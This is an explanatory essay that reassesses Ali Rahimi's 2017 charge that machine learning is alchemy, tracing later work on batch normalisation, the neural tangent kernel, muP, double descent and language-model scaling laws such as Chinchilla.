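# Ali Rahimi's charge that machine learning is alchemy, reassessed after scaling laws and large language models

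## 2017: the alchemy talk and LeCun's reply

In December 2017 Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, said at NIPS, the leading machine learning conference (now called NeurIPS), that machine learning had become alchemy. He meant that its practitioners got impressive results from methods they could not explain. Rahimi had written the speech with Ben Recht, and the two were accepting a prize for older work. Yann LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook and had helped develop the kind of neural network at issue, replied the next day that the charge was insulting, wrong and dangerous. Researchers still use the word "alchemy" when they argue about how well anyone understands machine learning systems.

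### How training works

Most of the quarrel was about neural networks. A neural network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Its first layer takes an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, multiplies it by a table of weights, applies a simple nonlinear function (a common one turns every negative number into zero) and passes the result to the next layer, which does the same with its own weights. To train the network, engineers feed in examples whose right answers they know and compute the loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. They then shift every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, and repeat the process many times. This method is called gradient descent. *Why Momentum Really Works* retells a popular story that pictures it as a man walking down a hill by the steepest path. Engineers choose the step size,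 and variants such as Adam adjust it separately for each weight during training.

The walker may stop, or slow to a crawl, far above the lowest ground. Even a network with a low loss on its training examples may have a high test error, meaning that it does badly on new examples, which are what its users care about. Mathematicians can often work out in advance when either problem will occur in simple models, but in 2017 they mostly could not do so for deep networks, which have many layers.

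### The prize paper and its puzzle

In 2017, Rahimi and Recht won the NIPS Test of Time award for *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines*, a paper from a decade earlier. The paper introduced a way to speed up kernel machines, which many researchers preferred to neural networks when it was published. A kernel is a function that scores how similar two inputs are, and a kernel machine makes predictions by comparing a new input with the training examples. With half a million examples, training could take days.

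Their method replaces the comparisons with a fixed number D of random features. Draw D random directions. Measure how far the input lies along each direction, add a random shift, and take the cosine. The prediction is a weighted sum of these cosines:

f(x) = w₁ cos(ω₁·x + b₁) + … + w_D cos(ω_D·x + b_D)

The directions ω and shifts b stay fixed at their random initial values. Training fits only the weights w by ordinary linear regression, which is very fast. If the directions come from the distribution given by the kernel's Fourier transform, the average product of two inputs' features approximates the kernel's similarity score for them.

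Rahimi and Recht proved that, with D random features, the chance of missing the true score for one pair of inputs by ε or more is at most 2 exp(−Dε²/2). By that formula, being 95 per cent sure of landing within 0.01 requires about 74,000 features, and covering all pairs at once takes more. Their experiments mostly used a few hundred. On a census dataset of 18,000 examples, 500 features gave an error of 5 per cent after 36 seconds of training, compared with 9 per cent after 13 minutes for an exact kernel machine. On a forest-cover dataset of 522,000 examples, even 5,000 cosine features left an error of 11.6 per cent, compared with 2.2 per cent for the exact method, although another kind of random feature in the same paper matched the exact result.

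Rahimi admitted on stage that a few hundred features had worked where the theory called for tens of thousands, and that he and Recht had not known why. It took them two more papers to find out, *Uniform approximation of functions with random bases* and *Weighted Sums of Random Kitchen Sinks* (Rahimi and Recht, 2008). The random functions serve directly as building blocks for the predictor, so the goal should have been a weighted sum that fits the data well, rather than a copy of the kernel. *Weighted Sums of Random Kitchen Sinks* bounds the test error in terms of the number of examples and the number of random functions. A 2017 result by Rudi and Rosasco, summarised in slides by Darges (2023), brought theory even closer to practice, requiring on the order of √n log n features for n examples. Ignoring constants, that is about 1,900 for a dataset of 32,000 examples on which Rahimi and Recht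 had used 500.

Rahimi credited the "rigor police", theorists in the NIPS audience whose questions speakers dreaded, with keeping authors honest about such gaps. He complained that the field had lost that habit.

### What Rahimi charged

Rahimi's first example was a small network that should have been easy to understand. It has two layers and no nonlinearity, so it only multiplies its input by one matrix and then by another. The task is to reproduce a third matrix, A, and the layers are wide enough to do so exactly, so a loss of zero is possible. But A is badly conditioned, meaning that it stretches some inputs far more than others. The condition number is the ratio of the greatest stretch to the least, and Rahimi gave it as 10²⁰ in the talk. Gradient descent reduced the loss for a while and then stalled.

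A colleague objected that 10²⁰ seemed high. In *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), posted the following week, Rahimi and Recht reported similar behaviour at 10⁵ and released the code as a notebook, *Gradient Descent Doesn't Find a Local Minimum*. The notebook runs plain gradient descent and Adam with four step lengths each, for 3,000 steps per run. The loss falls by a few orders of magnitude but does not reach zero. More data would not help, since minimising the exact average loss gives much the same curves. For contrast, the notebook also runs Levenberg–Marquardt, an older optimiser that solves a small least-squares problem at every step.

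In the code for Rahimi and Recht's example, the ten-by-six matrix A typically has a true condition number in the tens or low hundreds, whatever the stated figure. The code makes A by multiplying the ten rows of a random matrix by evenly spaced numbers from 1 up to the stated figure, which leaves one row tiny and the other nine within a factor of nine of one another. If the version in the talk used the same recipe, it is no surprise that going from 10²⁰ to 10⁵ changed so little. The recipe also counts against the objection that even 10⁵ is too severe a test. According to that objection, the example shows nothing that a textbook does not, because on a plain bowl-shaped loss with condition number κ, each step of the best fixed size shrinks the slowest part of the error by a factor of (κ − 1)/(κ + 1), so at 10⁵ the example's 3,000 steps would remove only about 6 per cent of it. The stall is real,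 but it is weaker evidence about bad conditioning than Rahimi and Recht supposed. Theorists have since proved fast convergence for such networks under stated conditions. *A Convergence Analysis of Gradient Descent for Deep Linear Neural Networks* requires roughly balanced starting weights, among other conditions, and shows that training can fail without them. *Linear Convergence of Gradient Descent for Finite Width Over-parametrized Linear Networks*, by Xu, Min and colleagues, relaxes the requirements on the starting weights.

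Rahimi also gave three examples of training that broke after trivial changes. In one, a practitioner named Boris saw his training collapse after someone changed how the software rounded numbers. The new procedure had rounded a setting of Adam from 0.999 to 1, a forbidden value that led to division by zero. Rahimi and Recht conceded in the addendum that this was a software bug, not a fault in the algorithm. They stood by the other two examples, in which adding up numbers in a different order sent gradient descent to a very different solution.

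Batch normalisation was Rahimi's most telling example, because by 2017 almost everybody used it. The method rescales the values that flow between layers, using their average and spread over a small batch of examples. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, reached the same accuracy on an image-recognition network with 14 times fewer training steps. They attributed the gain, plausibly, to a reduction in "internal covariate shift", which the paper defines as the change in the distribution of a network's activations (the values its layers put out) as its parameters change during training. The speed-up is evidence that the method works, but Rahimi wanted evidence that it reduces the shift and that reducing the shift makes training faster. Researchers did not test this until 2018. On stage he sounded more dismissive than he had intended, because in a moment of panic he skipped the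 sentence that praised how well batch normalisation works.

Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi* (2017) reported that Rahimi's speech credited alchemists with metallurgy, glass-making and various medicines. But they also believed that they could turn base metals into gold, and scientists had to dismantle two thousand years of their theories. Rahimi was worried because engineers were using machine learning to build systems that govern health care and mediate civic debate, and he wanted such systems to rest on "verifiable, rigorous, thorough knowledge".

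### LeCun's answer

In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, LeCun agreed that understanding is good but argued that inventing new methods and tricks is a separate goal, and that historically invention has come first. His examples were the telescope, which preceded optical theory, the steam engine, which preceded thermodynamics, and the aeroplane, radio and computer. He thought this was because theorists prefer simple phenomena and take up a complicated one only once it has practical importance.

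He then said that researchers had abandoned neural networks for more than ten years, despite ample evidence that they worked, because their losses are non-convex (they have many valleys) and nobody could guarantee that training would converge. Researchers turned instead to methods with proofs, among which he included "1957-style random feature methods", a dig at the prize paper. He compared staying with methods because they have a theory to looking for lost car keys under the street light while knowing that they fell somewhere else. He argued that attacking a successful community because its theory lags risks repeating that mistake, and likened it to blaming James Watt, who improved the steam engine, for not being Carnot, who founded its theory. He said that anyone unhappy with the state of understanding should work on the theory.

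The history LeCun cites is fair, and Rahimi had already granted most of it. It also supports Rahimi's request at least as well as it supports LeCun's complaint. Thermodynamics followed the steam engine because people such as Carnot asked why engines worked. If theorists take up a subject once it matters in practice, they should have been turning to deep learning by 2017.

LeCun's argument from the abandonment of neural networks is stronger, but it is aimed at people who would refuse a method until someone has proved a theorem about it. Rahimi and Recht denied wanting that. In the addendum they asked for "more effort in justification, not less invention". They considered better experiments the most important part of rigor, the kind in which a physicist varies one thing at a time to explain a puzzle. Theorems mattered less to them. That standard would hardly have excluded neural networks in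 the lean years, since LeCun's point is that the evidence for them was good.

LeCun had only the talk to go on, however, and it was easy to read the talk as he did. In it, Rahimi spoke fondly of an older NIPS and its stern theorists. Rahimi and Recht admitted that the phrase "rigor police" had backfired, and said they had meant an inner voice, not a squad of enforcers. Ferenc Huszár, a machine-learning researcher, wrote in *Alchemy, Rigour and Engineering* that LeCun was arguing against points Rahimi had not made, but he agreed with LeCun that engineers may adopt a method before its theory exists.

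In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi wrote that another researcher, Moritz Hardt, had also told him to work on the theory a year earlier. He said that a small group had made little headway and that his talk was a plea for help. He now called the problem one of pedagogy, because experts like LeCun had built their intuition over countless experiments, while newcomers saw only whole models that somehow worked. He asked the experts for "simple experiments, simple theorems" that would pass on some of that intuition.

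LeCun accepted the point about teaching but, according to Synced, said that simple theorems specific to neural networks might not exist, just as there is no general formula for the motion of three bodies under gravity. This is his best objection, and the addendum does not answer it. But it does not undermine the request for simple experiments or give a reason to avoid simple cases. The Windows on Theory blog post *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (February 2018) defended starting where the light is good when the aim is to map the terrain rather than find the keys.

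### From complaint to claims

Huszár soon supported the part of the charge that concerned experiments. He described how researchers adjust a new method until it works, run it many times and report the best result, which makes the published evidence weaker than it looks. He had found theoretical faults in two popular techniques, but reviewers answered that the techniques did well in practice. In response to LeCun's point that the field had once dismissed neural networks for lacking proofs, Huszár argued that it now dismissed new ideas for lacking record scores.

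In 2018 Rahimi and colleagues followed up with a short position paper at a workshop at ICLR, another large machine-learning conference. They argued that experimental standards had not kept up with the pace of results and that this had slowed progress in places, for instance when researchers credited a new design with gains that better tuning of an old one would have given. They blamed the incentives to publish quickly. They recommended tuning the old method as carefully as the new one, removing new components one at a time to see which matter, breaking results down by type of data, and reporting at least one case in which the new method does not win.

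The speech and the addendum contain four claims specific enough to check against what came later, though "alchemy" itself is too vague to test.

1. Core methods lack explanations. Batch normalisation was the main example, and the claim weakens whenever somebody offers an explanation of such a method that survives an experiment designed to refute it.
2. Training behaves in ways nobody can predict. Besides the stall and the sensitivity to the order of addition, Rahimi and Recht pointed out that a faster optimiser can give worse test error, because engineers have adapted their networks to gradient descent. Reliable forecasts of how a training run will turn out would count against them.
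3. Experiments chase scores more than explanations. This is a claim about what researchers do and what reviewers reward, and it could remain true even if the theory improved.
4. High-stakes systems need better-founded knowledge than the field has. This one is partly a value judgement. Its factual side is whether engineers can tell in advance where a system will fail, and whether test scores are enough to tell them.

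## 2018 to 2020: what theory explained, and what it left out

### The random-label experiment

A year before the talk, Recht had helped to show how little the existing theory explained. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016), which Recht and Moritz Hardt co-wrote, compared standard image-recognition networks trained on ordinary data with the same networks trained on a copy in which every label was random. A picture of a frog might be labelled "truck". The optimiser and its settings were the same in both cases.

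On CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes, a network with 1.65 million parameters fitted random labels perfectly, even though such labels contain nothing to learn. Training took only modestly longer than with the true labels. The network's accuracy on test images was 9.8 per cent, about what guessing gives. When trained on the true labels, the same network also fitted its training set perfectly, but it classified 85.8 per cent of the test images correctly. It did so without data augmentation or weight decay, two common guards against overfitting, and adding both raised the figure only to 89.1 per cent. On ImageNet, with 1.28 million images in 1,000 classes, a larger network matched 95.2 per cent of the random training labels.

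These results undercut the usual explanations of low test error. One is based on capacity. If a network can represent only a few patterns, fitting the training data is evidence that it has found a real one. Rademacher complexity measures capacity by how well the best choice of weights can match random labels of +1 and −1. The experiment suggests a value near 1, the maximum, which makes the guarantee on test error useless. Another explanation is based on uniform stability, a limit on how much the trained model can change when somebody replaces one training example. That limit does not depend on the labels, so it cannot explain why one run generalised and the other did not. Any explanation based only on the architecture, the number of parameters and the training algorithm has the same problem.

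Zhang and colleagues looked for a clue in linear models, where gradient descent started from zero finds the solution with the smallest norm (the smallest sum of squared weights) among all those that fit the data. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, such a solution had a test error of only 1.2 per cent. Preprocessing the images cut the error to 0.6 per cent but raised the norm from about 220 to 390, so they concluded that a small norm was at most a small part of the explanation. However, norms computed on differently processed inputs are hard to compare, and researchers soon returned to small norms as a possible explanation.

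### Batch normalisation

Within six months, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018) had addressed Rahimi's complaint about batch normalisation with an experiment. Their paper, *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, cited his talk and thanked him and Recht for comments. The official explanation was that batch normalisation works by keeping each layer's inputs stable, so they kept the method but made the inputs unstable. In an image network trained on CIFAR-10, they added noise after each batch normalisation layer and changed the noise's mean and spread at every training step.

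The noisy network trained almost as well as one with ordinary batch normalisation, and much better than one without it, although its layer inputs were less stable than those of either. The same noise stopped the network without batch normalisation from training at all.

The official explanation could still hold if the mean and spread are the wrong things to measure, so Santurkar and colleagues also measured how much a layer's gradient changes after the earlier layers update. This is closer to what could disturb training. By this measure, batch normalisation often made the shift worse. A 25-layer linear network had almost no shift without batch normalisation. Adding it left the gradients before and after the update nearly uncorrelated, but the network trained far better.

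*How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018) proposed that batch normalisation makes the loss smoother. A gradient gives the slope at only one point, so a long step goes wrong if the slope changes abruptly a short way off. With batch normalisation, the gradient changed much less along the direction of the step, by a factor of nearly a hundred early in training, so engineers could safely take longer steps. The paper also proved bounds for inserting a single batch normalisation layer. They contain the factor γ²/σ², where σ is the spread of the layer's outputs before normalisation and γ is the scale applied afterwards. The smoothing therefore depends on γ and σ, and a survey, *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021), states that it holds in certain situations, for instance when γ is smaller than σ.

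The case against the old explanation has held up better than the new explanation. *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) called the noise experiment strong evidence but proposed that batch normalisation helps by letting training adjust the length and direction of a weight vector separately. *Graphs for deep learning representations* (2020) gives another account for networks with shortcut connections between layers, in which batch normalisation makes them rely on their shallower paths early in training. These explanations could all be true. Santurkar and colleagues found that other ways of normalising smooth the loss and help training about as much, which fits their account. But they never tested that account the way they had tested the old one, which would have meant removing the smoothness while keeping batch normalisation.

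### The neural tangent kernel

Other theorists asked where gradient descent ends up and how fast it gets there. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, answered this for extremely wide networks, and they built up to the answer from Rahimi and Recht's random features. Those models are easy to analyse because their output is linear in the trained weights. The output of a neural network is not linear in its parameters, but for small changes it is nearly so:

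f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + Σₚ (θₚ − θ₀ₚ) · ∂f(x; θ₀)/∂θₚ

Here θ is the list of parameters, θ₀ holds their starting values, and ∂f/∂θₚ is the rate at which the output changes with parameter p. The derivatives at the random starting point act as random features. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) adds up their products for two inputs:

Θ(x, x′) = Σₚ ∂f(x)/∂θₚ · ∂f(x′)/∂θₚ

It measures how strongly a training step on x′ moves the output at x. With a squared loss, N training examples and very small steps, the output at any input x changes at the rate

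df(x)/dt = −(1/N) Σᵢ Θ(x, xᵢ) · (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)

If Θ were constant, this would be a linear equation and easy to solve. Ordinarily Θ changes as the parameters change. Jacot and colleagues proved that, as the hidden layers grow infinitely wide, Θ approaches a fixed function and remains constant throughout training. That function depends only on the network's depth, its nonlinearity and the variance of its initial weights.

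In this limit, training is predictable. The error on the training set splits into components, each of which shrinks like e^(−λt), where λ is the corresponding eigenvalue of the kernel. If every λ is positive, the loss goes to zero, and training stalls when only components with small eigenvalues remain. For a batch of 512 MNIST digits, the largest eigenvalue was 0.0457 and the next 0.00108, so the second component takes about 42 times as long to shrink by the same proportion. Jacot and colleagues trained networks of width 100, 1,000 and 10,000 and found that the wider ones followed the predicted path more closely. Rahimi had wanted predictions like these, although the network in his own example was far too narrow for the theorem to apply.

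A network with two parameters shows when the linear approximation fails. Let f = a·w·x, start from a = w = 1, and train on the single input x = 1, so that the output starts at 1. The derivative with respect to each parameter is 1, so the approximate output is 1 plus the changes in a and w. Gradient descent changes a and w equally. If the target is 1.2, each must reach √1.2, a move of about 0.095, close to the 0.1 that the approximation gives. If the target is 9, each must reach 3, a move of 2, but the approximation gives a move of 4. The kernel, a² + w², grows from 2 to 18 in the second case, so no theory with a constant kernel could describe it.

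Each parameter has to move less in a wider network. Suppose a network has n hidden units and computes f = (a₁w₁ + … + aₙwₙ)x/√n, with random starting weights of typical size 1. To raise the output by 8, each parameter has to move by only about 4/√n, because all the changes add to the output. With 10,000 units that is 0.04, which is small enough for the linear approximation to be very accurate.

### Feature learning and tuning

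The small moves also limit the theory. Each hidden unit responds to an input almost exactly as it did at random initialisation, so the limit excludes feature learning, the development of new internal representations of the inputs. The lower layers still contribute to the output through the combined effect of many tiny changes, as Jacot and colleagues point out, but the kernel is fixed before the network has seen any data. The same formula would measure similarity in a network meant for X-rays and in one meant for photographs of birds. Most practitioners think that learned representations are a large part of why deep networks beat kernel machines. The NTK remains useful for proofs, and *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024) credits it with reviving the study of kernel regression, though the paper aims to go beyond the NTK, as its subtitle indicates.

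The solution is to change how the starting weights and step sizes depend on width. If the sum in the example is divided by n instead of √n, and the step sizes grow to match, the parameters must move by an amount that does not shrink as the network widens. The hidden units then change noticeably even at infinite width. In 2021, Greg Yang and Edward Hu published a general version, the maximal update parametrisation (μP), which scales every layer so that each learns at a rate independent of width.

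This had a practical use in choosing the step size and other settings for large models, which are too expensive to train many times. With the usual scaling, settings that work on a small model often fail on a large one. In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) found that the best step size for a simple network on CIFAR-10 shifted roughly tenfold under that scaling as width went from 256 to 8,192, but hardly moved under μP. The usual scaling does have a stable limit if the step size shrinks in proportion to width, but it is the kernel limit, in which features stop changing, so small models that do learn features are a poor guide to it.

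The cleanest test compared two tuning methods on German-to-English translation, with the same computing budget for each and 25 repeats of each search. Five trials on the full model of 40 million parameters produced a median score of 35.00 on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality. Sixty-four trials on a model a quarter as wide, with the best settings copied to the full model under μP, produced 35.33. Copying the settings without μP made training diverge.

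They then tuned a model of 40 million parameters and used its settings for a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The tuning took 7 per cent as much computation as the main training run. The new model beat the published model of the same size and roughly matched one twice as large. Part of the gain may have come from its different form of attention (the mechanism by which the network relates words to one another) and higher numerical precision. The theory covers only width. For depth, batch size and length of training, Yang and colleagues had experiments but no derivation, and settings that control overfitting did not transfer. They also could not explain why the best step size stabilizes at modest widths while the loss keeps improving, even though the method depends on this.

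### Double descent

Neither the NTK nor μP accounts for the low test error of networks that could have memorised random labels. Textbooks taught that test error follows a U as a model gains parameters, falling while the model picks up real structure and rising once it starts to fit noise. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) extended the curve with experiments in which test error peaked at the size where the model could just fit its training data, then fell again as models grew larger, a pattern they named double descent.

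*Double Descent* (Trefethen, 2026) gives an example that involves no machine learning. Trefethen samples the function tanh(10x) at 51 evenly spaced points between −1 and 1 and fits polynomials of every degree from 0 to 100 by least squares. The error falls at first and then grows. At degree 50 the polynomial has 51 coefficients, enough to pass through every point, but it swings so far between them that the error exceeds ten million. Above degree 50, infinitely many polynomials pass through the points. The standard least-squares routine returns one that swings less, and the error drops steeply up to about degree 58. The error then stays well above zero, so the example reproduces the peak and the second descent but doesn't show that the largest model is a good one.

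Belkin and colleagues first fitted random-feature models to 10,000 MNIST digits. Test error peaked at 10,000 features, where the model did no better than guessing. With many more features, the error fell below its lowest value before the peak, and the exact kernel machine, which corresponds to infinitely many features, did better still. Few people had tried that many features, because Rahimi and Recht's method saves computing time only when there are far fewer features than examples. A network with one hidden layer, trained on 4,000 digits, behaved similarly, with a peak near 40,000 parameters (one for each pairing of example and class), or about 50 hidden units.

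Their explanation again relied on small norms. At the peak, only one solution fits the data, even if it is contorted. Beyond the peak, many solutions fit, and the procedure picks the one with the smallest norm, which tends to be smooth. In a one-dimensional illustration with ten data points, going from 40 random features to 4,000 cut the norm from about 695 to 159. For random features, the preference for the smallest norm follows from how the solution is computed, but for neural networks it was a conjecture that gradient descent has a similar preference.

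In *Deep Double Descent* (2019), Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues looked for the effect in networks that engineers used in practice. They trained a standard image network, ResNet18, at many widths for 4,000 passes over CIFAR-10, with 15 per cent of the labels deliberately wrong. Test error again peaked where the network could just fit the training set. They defined the effective complexity of a training procedure as the largest number of examples it can fit with almost no error, and conjectured that the peak occurs when this number is close to the number of examples available. If so, making the data harder to fit, for example by adding label noise or more examples, should move the peak towards larger models, and it did.

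The conjecture also led to two odder findings. The test error of a large network can fall, rise and fall again during a single training run, because longer training raises effective complexity. More data can also make a model worse, because it moves the peak in test error, sometimes to that model's size. For some sizes of translation model, training on 18,000 sentence pairs gave worse test results than training on 4,000.

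Nakkiran and colleagues admitted that they had no principled way to say how close is too close, and that the mechanism in deep networks was an open question. Wrong labels also made the peak much easier to see. Without them, CIFAR-10 gave only a plateau, although CIFAR-100, which has more classes, still gave a peak. In similar experiments on CIFAR-100, *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (2020) reports double descent in the test loss, but in the test error only when 20 per cent of the labels were corrupted. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) observes that the peak generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with size. This may be because early stopping and other guards against overfitting tend to remove it.

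Random features, the method from the prize paper, became a standard model in the theory of double descent because mathematicians can calculate the model's test error exactly in some settings. Research on the model produced some of the simple theorems Rahimi had asked for.

### Was there anything to explain?

Some critics think double descent never conflicted with the textbooks. Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, argue that the usual graphs put two different ways of adding parameters on one axis. The clearest case is the decision tree experiment by Belkin and colleagues, who first grew a single tree until it could grow no further and then averaged more and more trees. Each change on its own gives an ordinary curve with no second descent.

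The same happens less visibly with random features. With n training examples, each new feature up to the nth gives the model another quantity to fit. Past n, the smallest-norm solution is equivalent to a regression on n combinations of the features, and additional features only improve those combinations. By separating these two effects, Curth and colleagues could move the peak away from n or produce several peaks. When they replaced the parameter count with a measure of how many parameters the model effectively uses on new inputs, the curves became U-shaped again.

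This argument is convincing for the models they studied, and it removes the apparent contradiction. Adding features past n still lowers the test error, so the practical finding stands. They deliberately left out deep networks, the case that had made the effect famous.

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, makes a broader claim, that theorists have had the tools to explain all this for decades. Wilson traces double descent itself back some thirty years, and replies to Zhang and colleagues with an old bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, a model h trained on n examples satisfies

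true error ≤ training error + √( [ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)] / 2n )

P(h) is the weight one assigns to each possible model before seeing the data, with larger weights for models that have short descriptions. The formula depends on how far one can compress the model that training found, not on how many models the network could represent.

The bound gives different results for the two runs of the random-label experiment. Recording 50,000 random labels from ten classes takes about 166,000 bits, so a model that reproduces them cannot have a much shorter description. With that length, the square root in the formula is about 1.07, which limits the error only to 107 per cent and so guarantees nothing. Models trained on real labels can be far more compressible. Wilson cites a result by Lotfi and colleagues that, with 95 per cent probability, a model with millions of parameters has an error of at most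 16.6 per cent on CIFAR-10.

Wilson is right that Zhang and colleagues' result defeats only particular measures of complexity, not learning theory as a whole. But somebody has to train and compress a model before computing its bound, and the bound does not explain why training finds compressible models. Wilson answers that such solutions take up far more of the space of possible parameters than bad ones do. The paper cites experiments in which even guessing parameters at random until the training loss was low produced models that generalised competitively. This argument is plausible, but newer and less settled than the bound. Wilson does not claim that deep learning is fully understood, and names representation learning, which the NTK limit leaves out, as one thing that does set it apart. Theorists have not treated the matter as closed either. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026)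 still starts from the random-label puzzle, and *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* (2026) returns to double descent.

### Effect on the four claims

Rahimi and Recht's first claim, that core methods lack explanations, was correct about batch normalisation in 2017, since the accepted explanation failed the first serious test. The smoothing account weakens the claim somewhat, but there are several competing explanations. Wilson's argument weakens it more, because it applies to the low test error of large networks in general.

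μP is the strongest evidence against the claim that nobody can predict how training will behave, because it lets engineers forecast good settings for a model more than a hundred times larger than the one they tuned. The NTK gives fuller forecasts, but for networks that hardly anyone would want to use. Engineers know from double descent that a model tends to perform poorly when it can barely fit its data, but they usually have to train models to find that point.

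The random-label and noise experiments are counterexamples to the third claim, that researchers run experiments to get higher scores, because both were designed to explain something rather than set a record. But a few good papers can't show what reviewers usually reward. None of this work answers the fourth claim, about high-stakes systems, because it all concerns training speed or average error on test examples that resemble the training data. A hospital also needs to know which patients the system will get wrong.

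## 2020 to 2026: scaling laws predict loss better than abilities

### Fitting the curve

In the same month as Rahimi's talk, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) at the Chinese company Baidu reported in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* that error falls predictably as training data grows. They trained models for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. In all four, error fell as a power law, so each doubling of the data cut the error by about the same percentage. The exponents ranged from about 0.07 to 0.35, which means that a doubling cut the error by between 5 and 22 per cent, depending on the task. Existing theory suggested exponents of 0.5 or 1, and they described theirs as "yet to be explained by theoretical work".

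Most later work concerned language models, which learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains their loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model is given the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate". Its loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probabilities it assigns to the actual tokens in a test text. A loss of 1.94 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among e^1.94, or about seven, equally likely tokens, a number called the perplexity.

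In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI found power laws in this loss, some spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. Doubling the number of parameters cut the loss by about 5 per cent, as long as neither data nor computation was the limit. They advised anyone with ten times as much computation to make the model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much data. Developers of large models roughly followed this advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but both were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

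Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, showed that this was bad advice. They trained over 400 models at DeepMind and fitted the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the final loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which should equal the entropy of natural text, the part that nobody could predict. The second term is the penalty for having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the penalty for training on a limited number of tokens. A and B set the size of the penalties, and α and β set how fast they shrink. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, they give

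L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

For Gopher the sum is 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251, or about 1.99. Its shortage of data added about five times as much to the sum as its limited size did. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so the two designs need about the same amount of computation. Hoffmann and colleagues trained the smaller model, called Chinchilla, and it beat Gopher on most tests. The comparison was not perfectly controlled, because Chinchilla also had a better optimiser and kept a more precise copy of its weights during training.

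Kaplan and colleagues underestimated how fast the need for data grows with the compute budget. The error came from their training schedule. Engineers usually shrink the step size during a run, which lowers the loss. Kaplan's group used one schedule for every run and took readings partway through, while the steps were still large. Short runs therefore looked worse than they would have with schedules fitted to their length, and small budgets seemed to need more data than they did. Hoffmann and colleagues tested both recommendations at 10²¹ operations, and the 2.8-billion-parameter model that followed theirs beat the 4.74-billion-parameter model that followed Kaplan's.

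In this episode, a curve fit very well and still misled people about their most expensive decision. Researchers then found the cause by experiment, as Rahimi and Recht had asked them to do. Forecasts of loss became good enough to rely on. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. This is strong evidence against the claim that nobody can predict how training will turn out, though only for loss.

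### The dispute over the fit

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best model size for Gopher's compute budget in three ways. Two gave sizes much closer to the 70 billion parameters they chose, while the third, a fitted formula, gave 40 billion. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), by Besiroglu and colleagues, reconstructed part of the data from the published plots and found that the formula's constants did not fit it. The stated margins of error were also far too narrow, since they would have required over 600,000 training runs and DeepMind had probably done fewer than 500.

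Their own fit was E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37. With the unrounded values, Chinchilla's predicted loss becomes 1.82 + 0.08 + 0.08, or about 1.97. The total changes by only 2 per cent, but the penalty for limited data halves and the supposed entropy of text rises from 1.69 to 1.82. Two sets of constants can give nearly the same forecast while dividing the loss differently, which is a reason to be cautious about treating E as a fact about language.

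The practical advice still holds, because the new fit, like Hoffmann and colleagues' other two methods, implies that parameters and data should grow at about the same rate. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) counts the re-analysis as a reproduction of that result, and cites *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) as showing that the result withstands sizable perturbations. The usual rule of thumb, 20 tokens per parameter, minimises loss only for a fixed training budget. A company that expects heavy use may prefer to train a smaller model on more data, because it costs less to run. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, about 1,875 per parameter.

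### Why power laws?

Hoffmann and colleagues derived the shape of their formula from a standard way of splitting up error. They expected exponents of about 0.5, based on the theory they cited, but measured 0.34 and 0.28. Other theorists have tried to derive the exponents from properties of the data.

*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021) develops a version of a geometric explanation. Suppose each example consists of thousands of numbers, but the data lie close to a smooth surface with only d dimensions. If D examples are spread over that surface, the gap between neighbours shrinks like D^(−1/d). A network that joins neighbouring points with straight pieces makes an error proportional to the square of the gap. The loss is the square of the error, so it is proportional to the fourth power of the gap and falls like D^(−4/d). Halving the gaps takes four times as much data in two dimensions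 and 1,024 times as much in ten, which would explain why the loss falls so slowly.

By the same formula, an exponent of 0.28 implies about 14 dimensions. For parameters, Hoffmann and colleagues' exponent of 0.34 implies about 12 dimensions, while Kaplan and colleagues' 0.076 implies about 53. Much of that difference arises because the 2020 formula had no constant E. Testing the theory well therefore requires measuring the dimension separately rather than inferring it from a fitted curve.

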